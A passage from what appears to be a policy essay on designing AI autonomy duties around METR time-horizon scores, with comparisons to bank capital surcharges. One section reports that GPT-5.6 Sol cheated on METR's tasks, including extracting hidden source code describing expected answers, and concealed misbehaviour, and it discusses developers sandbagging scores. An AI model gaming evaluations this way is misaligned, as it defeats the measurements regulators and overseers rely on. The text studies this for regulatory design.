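| Cliff | 7% | 100 points | 7 | 27 |
| Tiers | 21% | 33 points | 7 | 15 |
| Sliding scale | Nearly all | Usually under 18 points | 7 | 9 |

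The typical error is again the square root of the average squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. If damage grows with the square of the mistake, the single threshold causes about ten times as much damage as the sliding scale does, and the tiers cause about three times as much. If damage is proportional to the mistake, measurement error gives legislators no reason to prefer any of the three designs.

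A regulator can't see an agent's true score, but it can repeat the test. The duty would typically vary between tests by about 22 points under the cliff, 13 under the tiers and 9 under the sliding scale. These figures understate the error for the cliff and the tiers because an agent that usually scores on the wrong side of a threshold gets the wrong duty fairly consistently.

With a single threshold at 8 hours, measurement error causes mistakes only for agents near the threshold, but that range is wide. An agent with a true horizon of 4.3 hours has a 5% chance of scoring above 8 hours, and an agent with a true horizon of 14.7 hours has a 5% chance of scoring below it. Between those points, a single test gives the wrong answer more than 5% of the time. At METR's growth rate, a leading developer's agents take seven to eight months to cross that range. Tiers have a similar range around each threshold,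 and the three ranges together cover almost 90% of the scale from 1 to 64 hours.

These comparisons measure each design against the duty it would impose if the test were perfect. They leave out the mismatch between duty and risk, a weakness of any design with few steps. If the ideal duty rises evenly with each doubling, the typical gap between the actual and ideal duty under a perfect test would be 29 points for the cliff, 10 for the tiers and zero for the sliding scale. With METR's error, the gaps would be about 30, 13 and 9.

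Measurement error therefore removes much of the sliding scale's advantage over tiers. The sliding scale is still more accurate, but with a noisy test it beats three steps by only about 4 points. The single threshold barely gets worse because its main fault is crudeness. At the larger error of METR's older test, the gaps would be about 33 for the single threshold, 17 for the tiers and 14 for the sliding scale.

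### When scoring choices change the result

METR also has to choose how to analyze the results, and reasonable choices can move an agent across a threshold. METR scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes on all its tasks, but at 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone, which make up about 85% of the set. Most other models' scores changed by 5% to 10% when only the private tasks were used.

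That choice alone would take Opus 4.6 from 100 points to zero under the cliff, from 67 to 33 under the tiers, and from 60 to 47 under the sliding scale. The drop came almost entirely from a few public tasks on AI research, four of which Opus 4.6 completed much more often than Opus 4.5 had. METR asked Anthropic, which said it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks. Results on a few of the 228 tasks could therefore determine whether a developer owes $6 million a year.

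An agent's score can also fall when the agent gets better at short tasks. METR's fitted curve assumes that a capable agent almost never fails very short tasks. If one of the strongest agents fails a few, the curve flattens and the agent's 50% horizon rises. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under the sliding scale, this more reliable agent would owe about 7 points less.

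The analysis choices METR tried mostly lowered the scores of recent models. One correction for errors in the task lengths brought Opus 4.6 down to 7 hours 38 minutes, also below the 8-hour threshold, though METR considers that correction very uncertain. A law would have to specify these choices in advance, or a developer near the threshold would argue for whichever method exempted it.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

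The strongest case for a single threshold is an agent whose score is uncertain but well above it. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The score depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

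| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Cliff | Tiers | Sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 100 | 67 | 58 |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three scores are above 8 hours, so under the cliff OpenAI would owe the full duties whichever one the regulator used. Under the sliding scale, the choice between the first two would make a difference of 42 points, or $2.5 million a year, so OpenAI would have good reason to dispute it. The regulator would have to settle a technical question that METR left open, since METR considered none of the three scores a robust measurement.

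Even here, a single threshold could misclassify the agent, because the lowest score's interval includes values below 8 hours. If the uncertainty is roughly normal on a log scale, there is about a one-in-four chance that the true horizon is below the threshold. The single threshold also loses its advantage for agents closer to 8 hours, such as Opus 4.6.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so an agent that cheats more gets a lower score, and its developer could face lighter duties under the tiers or the sliding scale. Yet METR listed cheating and concealing misbehaviour among the model's undesirable tendencies. METR thinks the test's prompts and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer with any influence over the prompts could lower its model's score by making cheating more likely.

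A law could avoid this by treating a high rate of cheating as a separate trigger, or by requiring further tests whenever cheating changes the score by more than a set amount. The law would also need an evaluator that can publish freely. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post, and warned that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

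### Errors that affect every agent

The comparison so far assumes that each agent's measurement error is independent of the others'. If so, some developers owe too much and others too little, and these errors partly cancel out across the industry. But METR gives agents the same tasks and fits the same kind of curve to their results, so a single fault in either can affect every agent's measurement.

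In March 2026, METR corrected how it fitted its curves, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Suppose four leading developers each have an agent with a true horizon of 7 hours, and an error of this size raises all four scores by 25%, to 8.75 hours. Under the cliff, all four wrongly owe the full duties, which total $24 million a year, but under the sliding scale they owe only about $1.3 million too much in total. If the true horizons are 20 hours instead, the developers owe the correct amount under the cliff and the tiers, but still owe about $1.3 million too much under the sliding scale.

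When the regulator corrected such a fault, the duties of all four developers would change on the same day. Developers under a single threshold might already have signed contracts with auditors. The duties would be hard to restore later, because developers who had just gained an exemption would resist losing it.

A change to the test affects agents differently. When METR moved to its new tasks in January, GPT-5's score rose by 55%, while the score for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The score for o3, an older OpenAI model, rose from 94 to 121 minutes. Under the tiered design, that increase would have taken o3 past the 2-hour threshold and added 33 points to its duties, compared with about 6 under the sliding scale.

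Legislators could fix the set of tasks in law, which would make the results more repeatable. METR's interval includes the variation that comes from choosing different tasks, so it overstates how much the score would vary if METR ran the same tasks again. When METR ran its new tasks on two different software platforms, o3 scored 116 minutes on one and 119 on the other. Fixing the tasks would also make comparisons between rival developers fairer, because they would face the same test.

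However, a fixed test can give consistent but wrong scores. If its tasks suit AI agents unusually well, every score will be too high, and repeating the test won't reveal the error. The regulator would have to check the scores against new tasks or evidence from real work.

Such evidence may also show that the error is growing. Naam argues that the gap is widening between projected time horizons and the length of the tasks that agents complete inside AI companies. His comparison uses projections from benchmarks, so it doesn't directly show an error in METR's tests. If he is right, though, an 8-hour score will correspond to less and less real work, and legislators would have to keep raising the 8-hour threshold, or both ends of the sliding scale, to match the same real ability.

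### What shading is worth

Understating a score can save a developer much more under a cliff than under tiers or a sliding scale, but mainly if the developer knows what its score will be. Suppose a developer understates its agent's horizon by 20%, or 0.32 doublings, so that an agent that would score exactly 8 hours scores 6.4. The developer saves all 100 points under the cliff, 33 under the tiers and about 5 under the sliding scale.

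Those are the largest possible savings, but a developer that has to act before an unpredictable test can't count on them. If the agent's true horizon is 8.9 hours, understating it by 20% lowers the chance of scoring above 8 hours from 62% to 38%. The developer therefore expects to save only 24 points under the cliff.

| Design | Largest saving, score known in advance | Largest expected saving, score uncertain | Average saving over all agents |
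|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 100 | 24 | 5 |
| Tiers | 33 | 8 | 5 |
| Sliding scale | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Developers again gain the same amount on average from understating autonomy under either design. With a single threshold, a few developers gain a lot, while with a sliding scale nearly all of them gain a little.

A regulator can keep developers in the middle column by using tasks they haven't seen and withholding provisional scores. A developer that can watch the results come in and then dispute a few runs is back in the first column. Free retests are nearly as bad, unless the regulator averages the results, as happens under American fuel-economy rules. For an agent with a true horizon of 10 hours, averaging three independent tests would lower the chance of scoring below 8 hours from 27% to about 15%.

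The value of shading also depends on how fast the developer's agents are improving. At METR's growth rate, 20% is about six weeks of progress. Under the cliff, a developer whose agents improved smoothly would delay $6 million a year of duties by six weeks, saving about $690,000 in total. Under the sliding scale it would save the same amount, spread over the roughly two years its agents take to go from 1 to 64 hours. A company that sells the same 9-hour agent for years could save $6 million every year under the cliff by getting its score below 8 hours.

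### Caution under an uncertain standard

Uncertainty also affects how capable developers choose to make their agents. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) describes how a firm has opposing incentives when it doesn't know exactly what standard a court will apply. Extra care lowers its chance of being held liable, which can lead it to do more than the law requires. But it may also escape liability after breaking the rule, which can lead it to do less. The firm is more likely to overcomply when the uncertainty is small and to undercomply when it is large.

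Suppose a developer earns an extra $2 million a year for each doubling of its agent's horizon. With a perfect test and an 8-hour cliff, it would stop just below 8 hours unless it could build an agent with a horizon of more than 64 hours, which would earn enough to cover the $6 million cost of the duties. With METR's measurement error, the agent becomes more likely to score above 8 hours as its true horizon approaches the threshold. Near the threshold, the expected cost of the duties rises at a rate of about $4.5 million per doubling, more than twice what the developer gains.

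The developer would therefore stop at about 5 hours, where the rising cost of the duties overtakes the extra profit. But fewer developers would hold back, because a developer that could build an agent with a horizon of more than 32 hours would now earn more by building it. If lower autonomy means lower risk, the extra caution of those that do hold back may be welcome.

If the error were larger than about 1.2 doublings, expected duties would never rise by more than $2 million per doubling, and this developer would have no reason to hold back. The first GPT-5.6 Sol score implies an error of about 0.8 doublings, and the second implies about 2.5. A very unreliable test could therefore stop a cliff from deterring developers, although developers above the threshold would still usually have to commission audits.

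Under the sliding scale, expected duties rise by about $1 million per doubling whether or not the test is accurate, because scores that are too high and too low balance out. This developer would build the most capable agent it could. Under the tiers, each step costs $2 million, so with a perfect test the developer would hold some agents just below a tier. With METR's error, expected duties rise by at most $1.5 million per doubling, so it would never hold back. Measurement error can therefore make three tiers affect a developer much as a sliding scale would.

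### Tests that developers can manipulate

In *Test Design Under Falsification* (2022), Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta consider a regulator that wants to approve only applicants that meet its standard, and applicants that can pay to secretly falsify the evidence. They find that the best test sets a pass mark above the standard. It also gives some applicants that fall short of the standard a chance of approval, so they have less to gain from cheating.

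A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose shading costs a developer $2 million each time it halves its agent's reported horizon. The regulator exempts every agent that scores 2 hours or less, then lowers the chance of exemption to two in three at 4 hours, one in three at 8 hours and zero at 16 hours. A developer with an 8-hour agent has a one-in-three chance if it reports honestly. Shading to 4 hours would raise that to two in three, but the increase is worth $2 million and would cost $2 million, so the developer would gain nothing.

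A sliding scale that rises by $2 million per doubling from 2 to 16 hours would give developers the same incentive as a lottery over who needs an audit, which few legislators would accept. In general, shading stops being profitable when duties rise no faster than the cost of shading. If shading costs $2 million per doubling, developers wouldn't shade under the 1-to-64-hour scale, or under the tiers if they couldn't predict their scores. They would still shade near the cliff, where expected duties rise by up to $4.5 million per doubling.

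This argument depends on how much shading costs the developer. If a developer can lower an agent's score by leaving out one tool, shading may cost almost nothing, and in that case no design that ties duties to the score will prevent it. The regulator would have to make shading more expensive. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that technology for detecting falsification improves the best test, because the regulator can give suspicious results less weight. For AI agents, the regulator could give less weight to a low score if customers' records show the same agent finishing longer jobs.

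### Who has to prove the score

A law could also state which side bears the risk of an inaccurate test. If a developer were exempt only when it could show with 95% confidence that its agent was below 8 hours, then with METR's error the agent would have to score below 4.3 hours. If the regulator had to show with 95% confidence that the agent was above 8 hours, the duties would start at a score of 14.7 hours. The burden of proof can therefore matter more than whether the threshold is, say, 6 or 8 hours.

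The burden of proof also affects who wants a better test. If the developer has to prove that its agent is below the threshold, halving the error would raise the highest score that earns an exemption from 4.3 to 5.9 hours. An agent with a true horizon of 6 hours would then have a 46% chance of exemption instead of 19%, so the developer could save an expected $1.6 million a year by paying for more tasks or runs. If the regulator has to prove that the agent is above the threshold, the developer benefits from an unreliable test, because an agent with a true horizon of 12 hours would escape the duties about 71% of the time.

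Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, examine rules that put the burden on the provider, which pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on test evidence. They ask when such a scheme can lead every provider that breaks the rules to stay out and every provider that follows them to take part. Providers know more about their systems than the regulator does, and the test will sometimes be wrong because it uses a limited sample.

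The fee makes it unprofitable to apply in the hope of a lucky test result. If passing is worth $6 million and the fee is $300,000, the regulator must ensure that a rule-breaking system passes no more than 5% of the time, because 5% of $6 million is $300,000. Under the 8-hour threshold, developers would pay $300,000 to seek an exemption and get it only if their agent scored below 4.3 hours. A developer with an 8-hour agent would gain nothing on average by applying, and one with a 12-hour agent would expect to lose money. A developer with a 6-hour agent would expect to save about $1.15 million for its $300,000 fee, so it would apply even though it would usually fail.

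The scheme therefore leads the right developers to apply, but it does not make every test result correct. Many developers whose agents are actually below the threshold would still pay the fee and owe the full duties. Legislators could reduce this burden by refunding part of the fee, but that would also make it cheaper for developers above the threshold to apply in the hope of a wrong result.

Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can separate rule-breaking systems from compliant ones only if a random mixture of rule-breaking systems also breaks the rule. The set of rule-breaking systems must also include its own boundary. A threshold on an average, such as the share of 8-hour tasks that an agent completes, meets the mixture condition. If two agents each complete more than half of these tasks, a service that assigns each task to one of them at random also completes more than half. METR's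 time horizon may not meet the mixture condition, because it comes from a curve fitted to tasks of every length.

A law with several triggers can easily fail the condition. Suppose the duties apply to any agent that completes more than half of the 8-hour software tasks or more than half of the 8-hour hacking tasks. One agent completes 70% of the software tasks and 20% of the hacking tasks, and another does the reverse, so both are covered. If a company sent each request to one of them at random, its service would score 45% on both tests and the company would have no duties, although it is selling two covered agents.

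The regulator could close this loophole by covering every mixture of covered agents, but it would then also have to cover a single agent that scores 45% on both tests and isn't particularly strong at either. Singh and colleagues point out that checklists, in which a provider breaks the rules by failing any one item, typically have this problem. A simpler remedy for autonomy would be to test each underlying agent separately, though the developer would have to give the regulator access to more than the finished service.

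In one experiment, Singh and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had to tell water birds from land birds. Nearly all the water birds in the training pictures were in front of water, so a classifier could do well by looking at the background. The regulator set a fee of 15 units and capped a licence's value at 250. As the number of test pictures grew, the value of the licence for the classifier that relied less on the background rose to the cap, while the other classifier could not earn back its fee. The difference came mainly from hard examples, such as water birds on land.

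Autonomy tests have far fewer hard examples, and to add another 8-hour task, a skilled person must spend at least a working day on it, or the test must rely on an estimate. The proofs also assume that the test evidence comes from the service as customers use it and that providers respond to expected profit. A developer that weakens its agent only for the test violates the first assumption, whoever bears the burden of proof.

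## What happened when regulators replaced large steps with small ones

Regulators have seldom replaced large steps with small ones, so there is little direct evidence of the effects. Pakistan's tax reform removed the clusters below its old notches, but a tax bill is simpler than a safety duty. The closest parallel to a law based on AI test scores is the rule requiring the largest American banks to hold extra capital, because a yearly score determines the amount. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve, which writes this rule, proposed making each step a fifth as large.

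The Federal Reserve proposed replacing large steps with small ones but hadn't adopted the change by the beginning of December 2026, so nobody knows yet how the banks will respond. In the proposal, it explained what went wrong with large steps and what it thought it had to change besides their size.

### The score and the 2015 bands

Since 2016, the banks whose failure could do the most damage worldwide have had to hold more capital than other banks. Capital is funding from shareholders, who lose their money before depositors and other lenders do. The extra requirement, called a surcharge, is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. A bank that falls short faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

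The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) explains that the rule dates from 2015 and uses two scores. Method 1 combines twelve indicators of a bank's size, complexity, cross-border business, links with other financial firms, and how hard its services would be to replace. Each indicator is the bank's share of a worldwide total, and each of the five categories counts for one fifth of the score. A bank with 2% of the worldwide total for size gets 40 points in that category (0.02 × 0.2 × 10,000). A bank with a total of at least 130 points is subject to a surcharge.

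Such a bank then calculates a method 2 score. This score leaves out how hard the bank is to replace and instead counts its reliance on short-term wholesale funding, mostly large deposits and loans that can disappear quickly. It also multiplies the bank's dollar amounts by fixed numbers, so it doesn't depend on what other banks do. The bank must meet the higher of the two surcharges, and method 2 surcharges are about twice as high on average.

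Under method 2, a score from 130 to 229 brings a surcharge of 1.0%, and each further band of 100 points adds 0.5 percentage points. If a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets goes from 329 points to 330, it must hold another $5 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve chose wide bands so that a modest change in a bank's business would not usually change its surcharge.

### Scores near the top of a band

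The Federal Reserve has observed that method 2 scores tend to cluster just below the upper limit of a band, especially at the end of the year. It gives no count, and with only eight banks a count would prove little. The timing is a better clue that banks manage their scores, because the rule measures most of the indicators on a single day, 31 December.

Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, tested whether the banks shrink their indicators for that day. Using data from 2013 to 2019, they estimated how much more each indicator changed in the fourth quarter at the eight banks than at 20 other large banks. Only one of 13 indicators changed clearly. The face value of over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts such as interest-rate swaps that banks arrange outside exchanges, fell by 13.4% relative to the other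 banks. In the data that the Federal Reserve (2020) published with the study, total exposures fell by 0.8% and payments activity by 2.9%, changes small enough to be due to chance.

Berry and colleagues used records of interest-rate contracts going back to 1996 to check whether large banks trimmed their books every December for reasons other than the surcharge. After the surcharge began, the face value of large banks' swaps fell by about 10.4% in the fourth quarter, and that of their forward contracts by about 24.3%, again relative to other banks and allowing for earlier seasonal patterns. Options barely changed.

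Banks can cut face value quickly through compression. A bank that pays a fixed interest rate on $10 billion under one swap and receives the same rate on $9 billion under another can replace both with a single swap on $1 billion. The face value falls from $19 billion to $1 billion, but the bank is as exposed to interest rates as before. Compression removes redundant contracts, but it reduces the score far more than the risk.

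*How Do Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2021), a later paper by the same researchers, found no year-end fall in indicators that help decide whether a bank owes a surcharge but not how large it is. It also found none in the two indicators that the rule already measured as averages over a quarter or a year. Both results are what one would expect if banks were lowering their year-end figures to reduce the surcharge. The second also suggests that averaging discourages this, although banks may find those two indicators harder to adjust.

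European banks seem to adjust different things. According to Berry and colleagues, a 2019 study by Markus Behn and colleagues found that EU banks in the yearly assessment cut their size and cross-border business in the fourth quarter. A 2021 study by Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik found that the EU banks subject to surcharges cut derivatives as well as cross-border claims and liabilities. Differences in data, methods and national rules may explain some of the disagreement. A bank can also stop overnight lending in late December and resume days later. The Federal Reserve warns that such habits can disrupt some markets, citing a 2024 working paper by Matthew Naylor and colleagues, among others.

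The entry threshold of 130 points doesn't seem to have had this problem. From 2013 to mid-2020, the highest method 1 score of any bank outside the group was 62, according to Berry and colleagues, so no bank was close enough for trimming to matter. Legislators could likewise set an autonomy threshold in a gap between existing agents, but leading time horizons are doubling every few months, so new agents would soon fill the gap.

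### Narrower bands and yearly averages

The proposal would replace the 100-point bands of method 2 with 20-point bands, with the rate rising by 0.1 percentage points per band. Scores up to 189 would bring 1.0%, scores from 190 to 209 would bring 1.1%, and so on. The table leaves out the other proposed changes, which would also alter the scores.

| Method 2 score | Surcharge under the 2015 rule | Surcharge with 20-point bands |
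|---|---|---|
| 235 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 280 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 325 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 335 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

A bank in the middle of an old band would keep the same surcharge, and the Federal Reserve says it doesn't intend the narrower bands to change the overall level of surcharges. But if scores cluster near the top of the old bands, narrowing the bands would raise surcharges on average, because banks would lose what they had gained from staying just under the next threshold.

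Under the current 2015 rule, a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 335 can cut its capital requirement by $5 billion by trimming six points. With narrow bands, the same trim would cut it by $1 billion. But a bank at 400 points has to trim 71 points to get any reduction under the 2015 rule, and would have to trim only 11 with narrow bands. As in the earlier examples of shading, the average reduction across all banks is the same either way.

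The second change would address this by having banks report most indicators as averages of daily or monthly values over the year. Suppose derivatives contribute 50 of the bank's 335 points, and the bank cuts their face value by 13.4% for the last ten business days of December. Its score on 31 December is 328, so under the 2015 rule its surcharge drops by half a percentage point. Averaged over about 250 business days, the same cut lowers the score by less than 0.3 points and leaves the surcharge unchanged.

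The Federal Reserve estimates that averaging would raise method 2 scores by about 2%, mostly through derivatives. That is eight points on a score of 400. So the year-end trimming probably wasn't hiding a huge amount of risk, but eight points can be enough to bring a bank that is just over a threshold back under it.

Averaging stops only temporary reductions in a bank's score. A bank that compresses its derivatives in January and keeps them compressed gets a lower score all year, even though its exposure to interest rates is the same. Berry and colleagues cite an estimate, from a sample of European contracts, that compression could eliminate about three-quarters of the face value.

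Averaging also requires frequent measurement, which is easy for banks because they already keep daily records of derivatives and securities. The Federal Reserve would accept monthly values for items such as cross-border claims, where the burden of daily counting would outweigh the benefit. AI developers don't have daily measurements of their agents' time horizons, and averaging a developer's scores over a year would understate what its current agents can do. If its best agent has a 16-hour horizon today and that horizon has grown at METR's estimated rate, the geometric mean over the year is about 6 hours, which would put the developer under an 8-hour threshold.

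For AI, averaging several tests of the same version would make more sense. Customers' records of how long agents work without help would come closer to daily data, though they depend on what customers ask for.

### More frequent changes

The obvious objection to small steps is that they keep changing a firm's duties. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the eight banks' method 2 scores rose by about 3.4% a year. At that rate, a bank with 400 points gains almost 14 points a year, so it would enter a new 100-point band roughly every seven years, but a new 20-point band every year and a half. Its finance department would have to plan for frequent changes, which the wide bands of 2015 were supposed to prevent. The Federal Reserve asked for comments on how narrow bands would affect capital planning.

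The objection seems weaker for capital than for many other duties. On $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, each new step is $1 billion of capital, which a large bank can usually cover by paying out less of its profit. A developer could adjust just as easily to an extra 20 hours of testing, but it couldn't adjust to needing a licence one year and not the next. The method therefore suits only duties that can vary in amount.

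Noisy tests make the problem worse for AI. With the error METR reported for Claude Opus 4.5, and the three tiers worth 33 points each, retesting the same agent would put it in a different tier about 30% of the time. With ten steps of 10 points, the duty would change about 70% of the time, usually by one or two steps. Ten steps would cut the typical gap between the actual duty and the ideal one from 13 points to about 9.4, but removing the steps altogether would cut it only to about 9. Each of the ten steps covers 0.6 doublings, roughly the size of the error, so there is little reason to make them narrower until the tests improve.

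Regulators can also smooth the results. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes meant to make a different capital requirement less volatile. That requirement depends on how a bank fares in a simulated crisis.

### Waiting before a duty applies

The surcharge rule already protects banks from brief increases by delaying them. A bank's surcharge in any year is the lower of the surcharges it calculated in the previous two years. In the Federal Reserve's example, a bank with a 2.0% surcharge calculates 2.2% from its data for the end of 2026. The increase wouldn't apply until January 2029. If the data for the end of 2027 give 2.1%, the surcharge rises to 2.1% in January 2029 instead of 2.2%. Decreases take effect a year sooner.

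This gives a bank time to raise capital or reduce its risk, and it stops one unusual year from raising its surcharge. A similar rule for AI would charge a developer only if an agent scored above 8 hours on two successive tests. Given METR's measurement error, an agent with a true horizon of 6.4 hours has a 27% chance of scoring above 8 hours on one test, but less than an 8% chance of doing so twice. But a developer whose agent has a true horizon of 10 hours would avoid the charge 47% of the time, compared with 27% under a single test. Legislators who worry more about missing a dangerous agent would have to average the tests instead.

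France has softened its headcount thresholds in a similar way, but without dividing them into smaller steps. Under a 2019 law, many of the duties that begin at 50 employees, where French firms bunch, apply only once a firm has been at or above the threshold for five consecutive calendar years. A single year below the threshold restarts the count. The law uses the average headcount over the year, so a few resignations in December have little effect.

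A firm that grows from 45 to 55 employees for a big order and then shrinks again never owes these duties, so they give it no reason to turn the order down. A firm that stays above 50 still faces the whole jump, but five years later. At an interest rate of 5%, the wait cuts the present value of the duties' cost by about 22%. The wait also lets a firm with 52 employees avoid the duties indefinitely, since it could average 49 for one year in every five. Some duties have a shorter wait, such as those tied to the works council's wider powers, which begin after 12 months.

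A five-year delay would be far too long for AI, because at METR's estimated growth rate the leading time horizon would double about 14 times. Even in the two years that banks get, it would grow nearly 50-fold. A delay makes more sense for a company whose product hovers around the threshold than for a frontier developer whose next model will be far above it. The delay should probably last for a set number of tests rather than years.

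### Moving the line instead

Regulators can also keep the step but raise the threshold. The EU's AI Act gives some relief, such as simpler technical documentation, to small and medium-sized firms, which by the EU's general definition have fewer than 250 employees. The 2026 amendments to the Act extended some of this relief to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and, roughly, no more than €150 million in turnover.

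This helps firms with between 250 and 750 employees, but the jump is now at 750. Its size depends on the duty. For breaking the rules on high-risk systems, most firms face a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while the smaller firms face whichever is lower. A firm with a turnover of €50 million that lost its relief would see its maximum fine rise from €1.5 million to €15 million. For a firm at the new turnover limit of €150 million, the maximum would rise from €4.5 million to €15 million.

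The two formulas give the same answer at a turnover of €500 million, where 3% is exactly €15 million. If the relief on fines ended there, and turnover alone decided who qualified, losing it would cost a firm nothing. Legislators can do the same for autonomy by ending a special rule at the point where it matches the ordinary one. Suppose the ordinary requirement is 400 hours of testing at any score, and small developers instead owe 50 hours for each hour of time horizon. Both rules require 400 hours of testing at a time horizon of 8 hours, so a small developer that loses its special rule there owes the same amount as before.

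### Arguments about the formula

Most of the public dispute over the bank proposal is about the numbers used to calculate the score rather than the size of the steps. Because method 2 uses fixed multipliers, scores rise with inflation and economic growth even if a bank becomes no more important relative to the economy. The eight banks' method 2 scores rose by 18% in total between 2019 and 2024, while their method 1 scores, which compare them with banks worldwide, fell by 3%.

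The Federal Reserve wants to divide most of the multipliers by 1.2 and then adjust them every year for economic growth. It also wants to reduce the weight of short-term wholesale funding, which has made up about 30% of method 2 scores instead of the intended 20%. Together the changes would cut the eight banks' method 2 scores by 22%. The Federal Reserve also considered three other ways to update the multipliers, which would cut scores by 17% to 33%. For a bank with 500 points, the surcharge under the new bands could be from 1.8% to 2.2%, depending on which method the Federal Reserve chose. That 0.4-point range is twice the largest change that the narrower bands alone would make to a bank's surcharge.

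The largest banks want bigger surcharge cuts. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026) argue in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, a note for the banks' trade group, that the proposal only partly corrects for economic growth. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that the big banks have also asked for a calculation that makes them look smaller relative to the economy, and that some object to the treatment of wholesale funding. Walker (2026) reports in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that six American banks have higher surcharges under the present rule than international standards would require, and that the gap is the widest on record.

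Critics on the other side think the banks already have too much influence. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has sued the Federal Reserve and its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, accusing her of meeting Wall Street chiefs in secret to shape the new capital rules. In November the Federal Reserve asked the judge to dismiss the case as premature because the rules were still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). The suit is about the wider capital package, which Portfolio says would lower the big banks' requirements by roughly 5%.

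Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the surcharge rule to be final shortly, but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Bankers expect few changes to the text. The new rule would take effect two quarters after adoption, so nobody will know whether the clusters have disappeared until the first scores based on a full year of averages exist, probably in 2028 or later.

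Legislators writing AI laws should expect the same shift in the argument. Once a law has many small steps or a smooth formula, a developer gains much more by changing how the test counts cheating or which tasks it includes than by disputing one threshold. Banks and regulators can at least argue from neutral public figures such as economic growth, but there is no equivalent for autonomy scores yet.

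### Gaming a scale that has no steps

Bank capital rules also provide evidence about scales with no steps. International rules introduced in the 2000s let large banks use their own models to calculate many of the weights in their risk-weighted assets. The bank estimates how likely a borrower is to default, and the required capital rises smoothly with the estimate. If a $100 million loan requires $8 million of capital at a weight of 100%, it requires $6.4 million when the bank's model produces a weight of 80%. Banks have no threshold to bunch around, but every reduction in the estimate saves them money.

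In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied what German banks did with this freedom. They used records of individual loans to compare each bank's estimates with the defaults that followed. The banks underestimated default rates by between half a percentage point and one percentage point. They also charged higher interest on loans made under the new system, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than the models implied. Capital requirements fell at the large banks that used models, and those banks increased their lending at the expense of smaller ones that didn't. Berry and colleagues list this study among seven that show banks responding to capital rules when they set their own risk estimates.

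Some inputs to the surcharge score have also been weak measures of risk. The wholesale-funding part of method 2 is 350 times the bank's weighted short-term funding divided by its risk-weighted assets. A bank with $200 billion of such funding and $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets gets 70 points. If it adds risky loans until those assets reach $1.25 trillion, it gets 56 points with the same funding. The Federal Reserve wants to stop dividing by risk-weighted assets. It also wants to count derivatives in the measure of cross-border business, because banks can currently use them to restructure an exposure and lower the measure without lowering the risk.

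An autonomy law could have the same flaw if it used a ratio. If a developer's duties became lighter as people approved a larger share of its agent's actions, the developer could raise that share by adding hundreds of harmless actions that need approval. The agent would still make just as many risky payments on its own.

Regulators have responded to the problem with models partly by limiting how much a bank can gain from them. Under a 2017 international agreement, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of the total under regulators' standard weights. If the standard weights give $1 trillion and the bank's models give $600 billion, the bank must use $725 billion. With a similar floor, AI developers could run their own tests while the regulator ran a simpler standard one. If a developer's test implied 100 hours of outside testing and the standard test implied 400, the developer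 would owe 290.

A floor limits the damage from a bad estimate but doesn't show that the estimate is bad. Behn, Haselmann and Vig could show that the estimates were too low only because someone had recorded which loans defaulted. Customers' records could serve the same purpose for agents if they include the jobs that agents fail.
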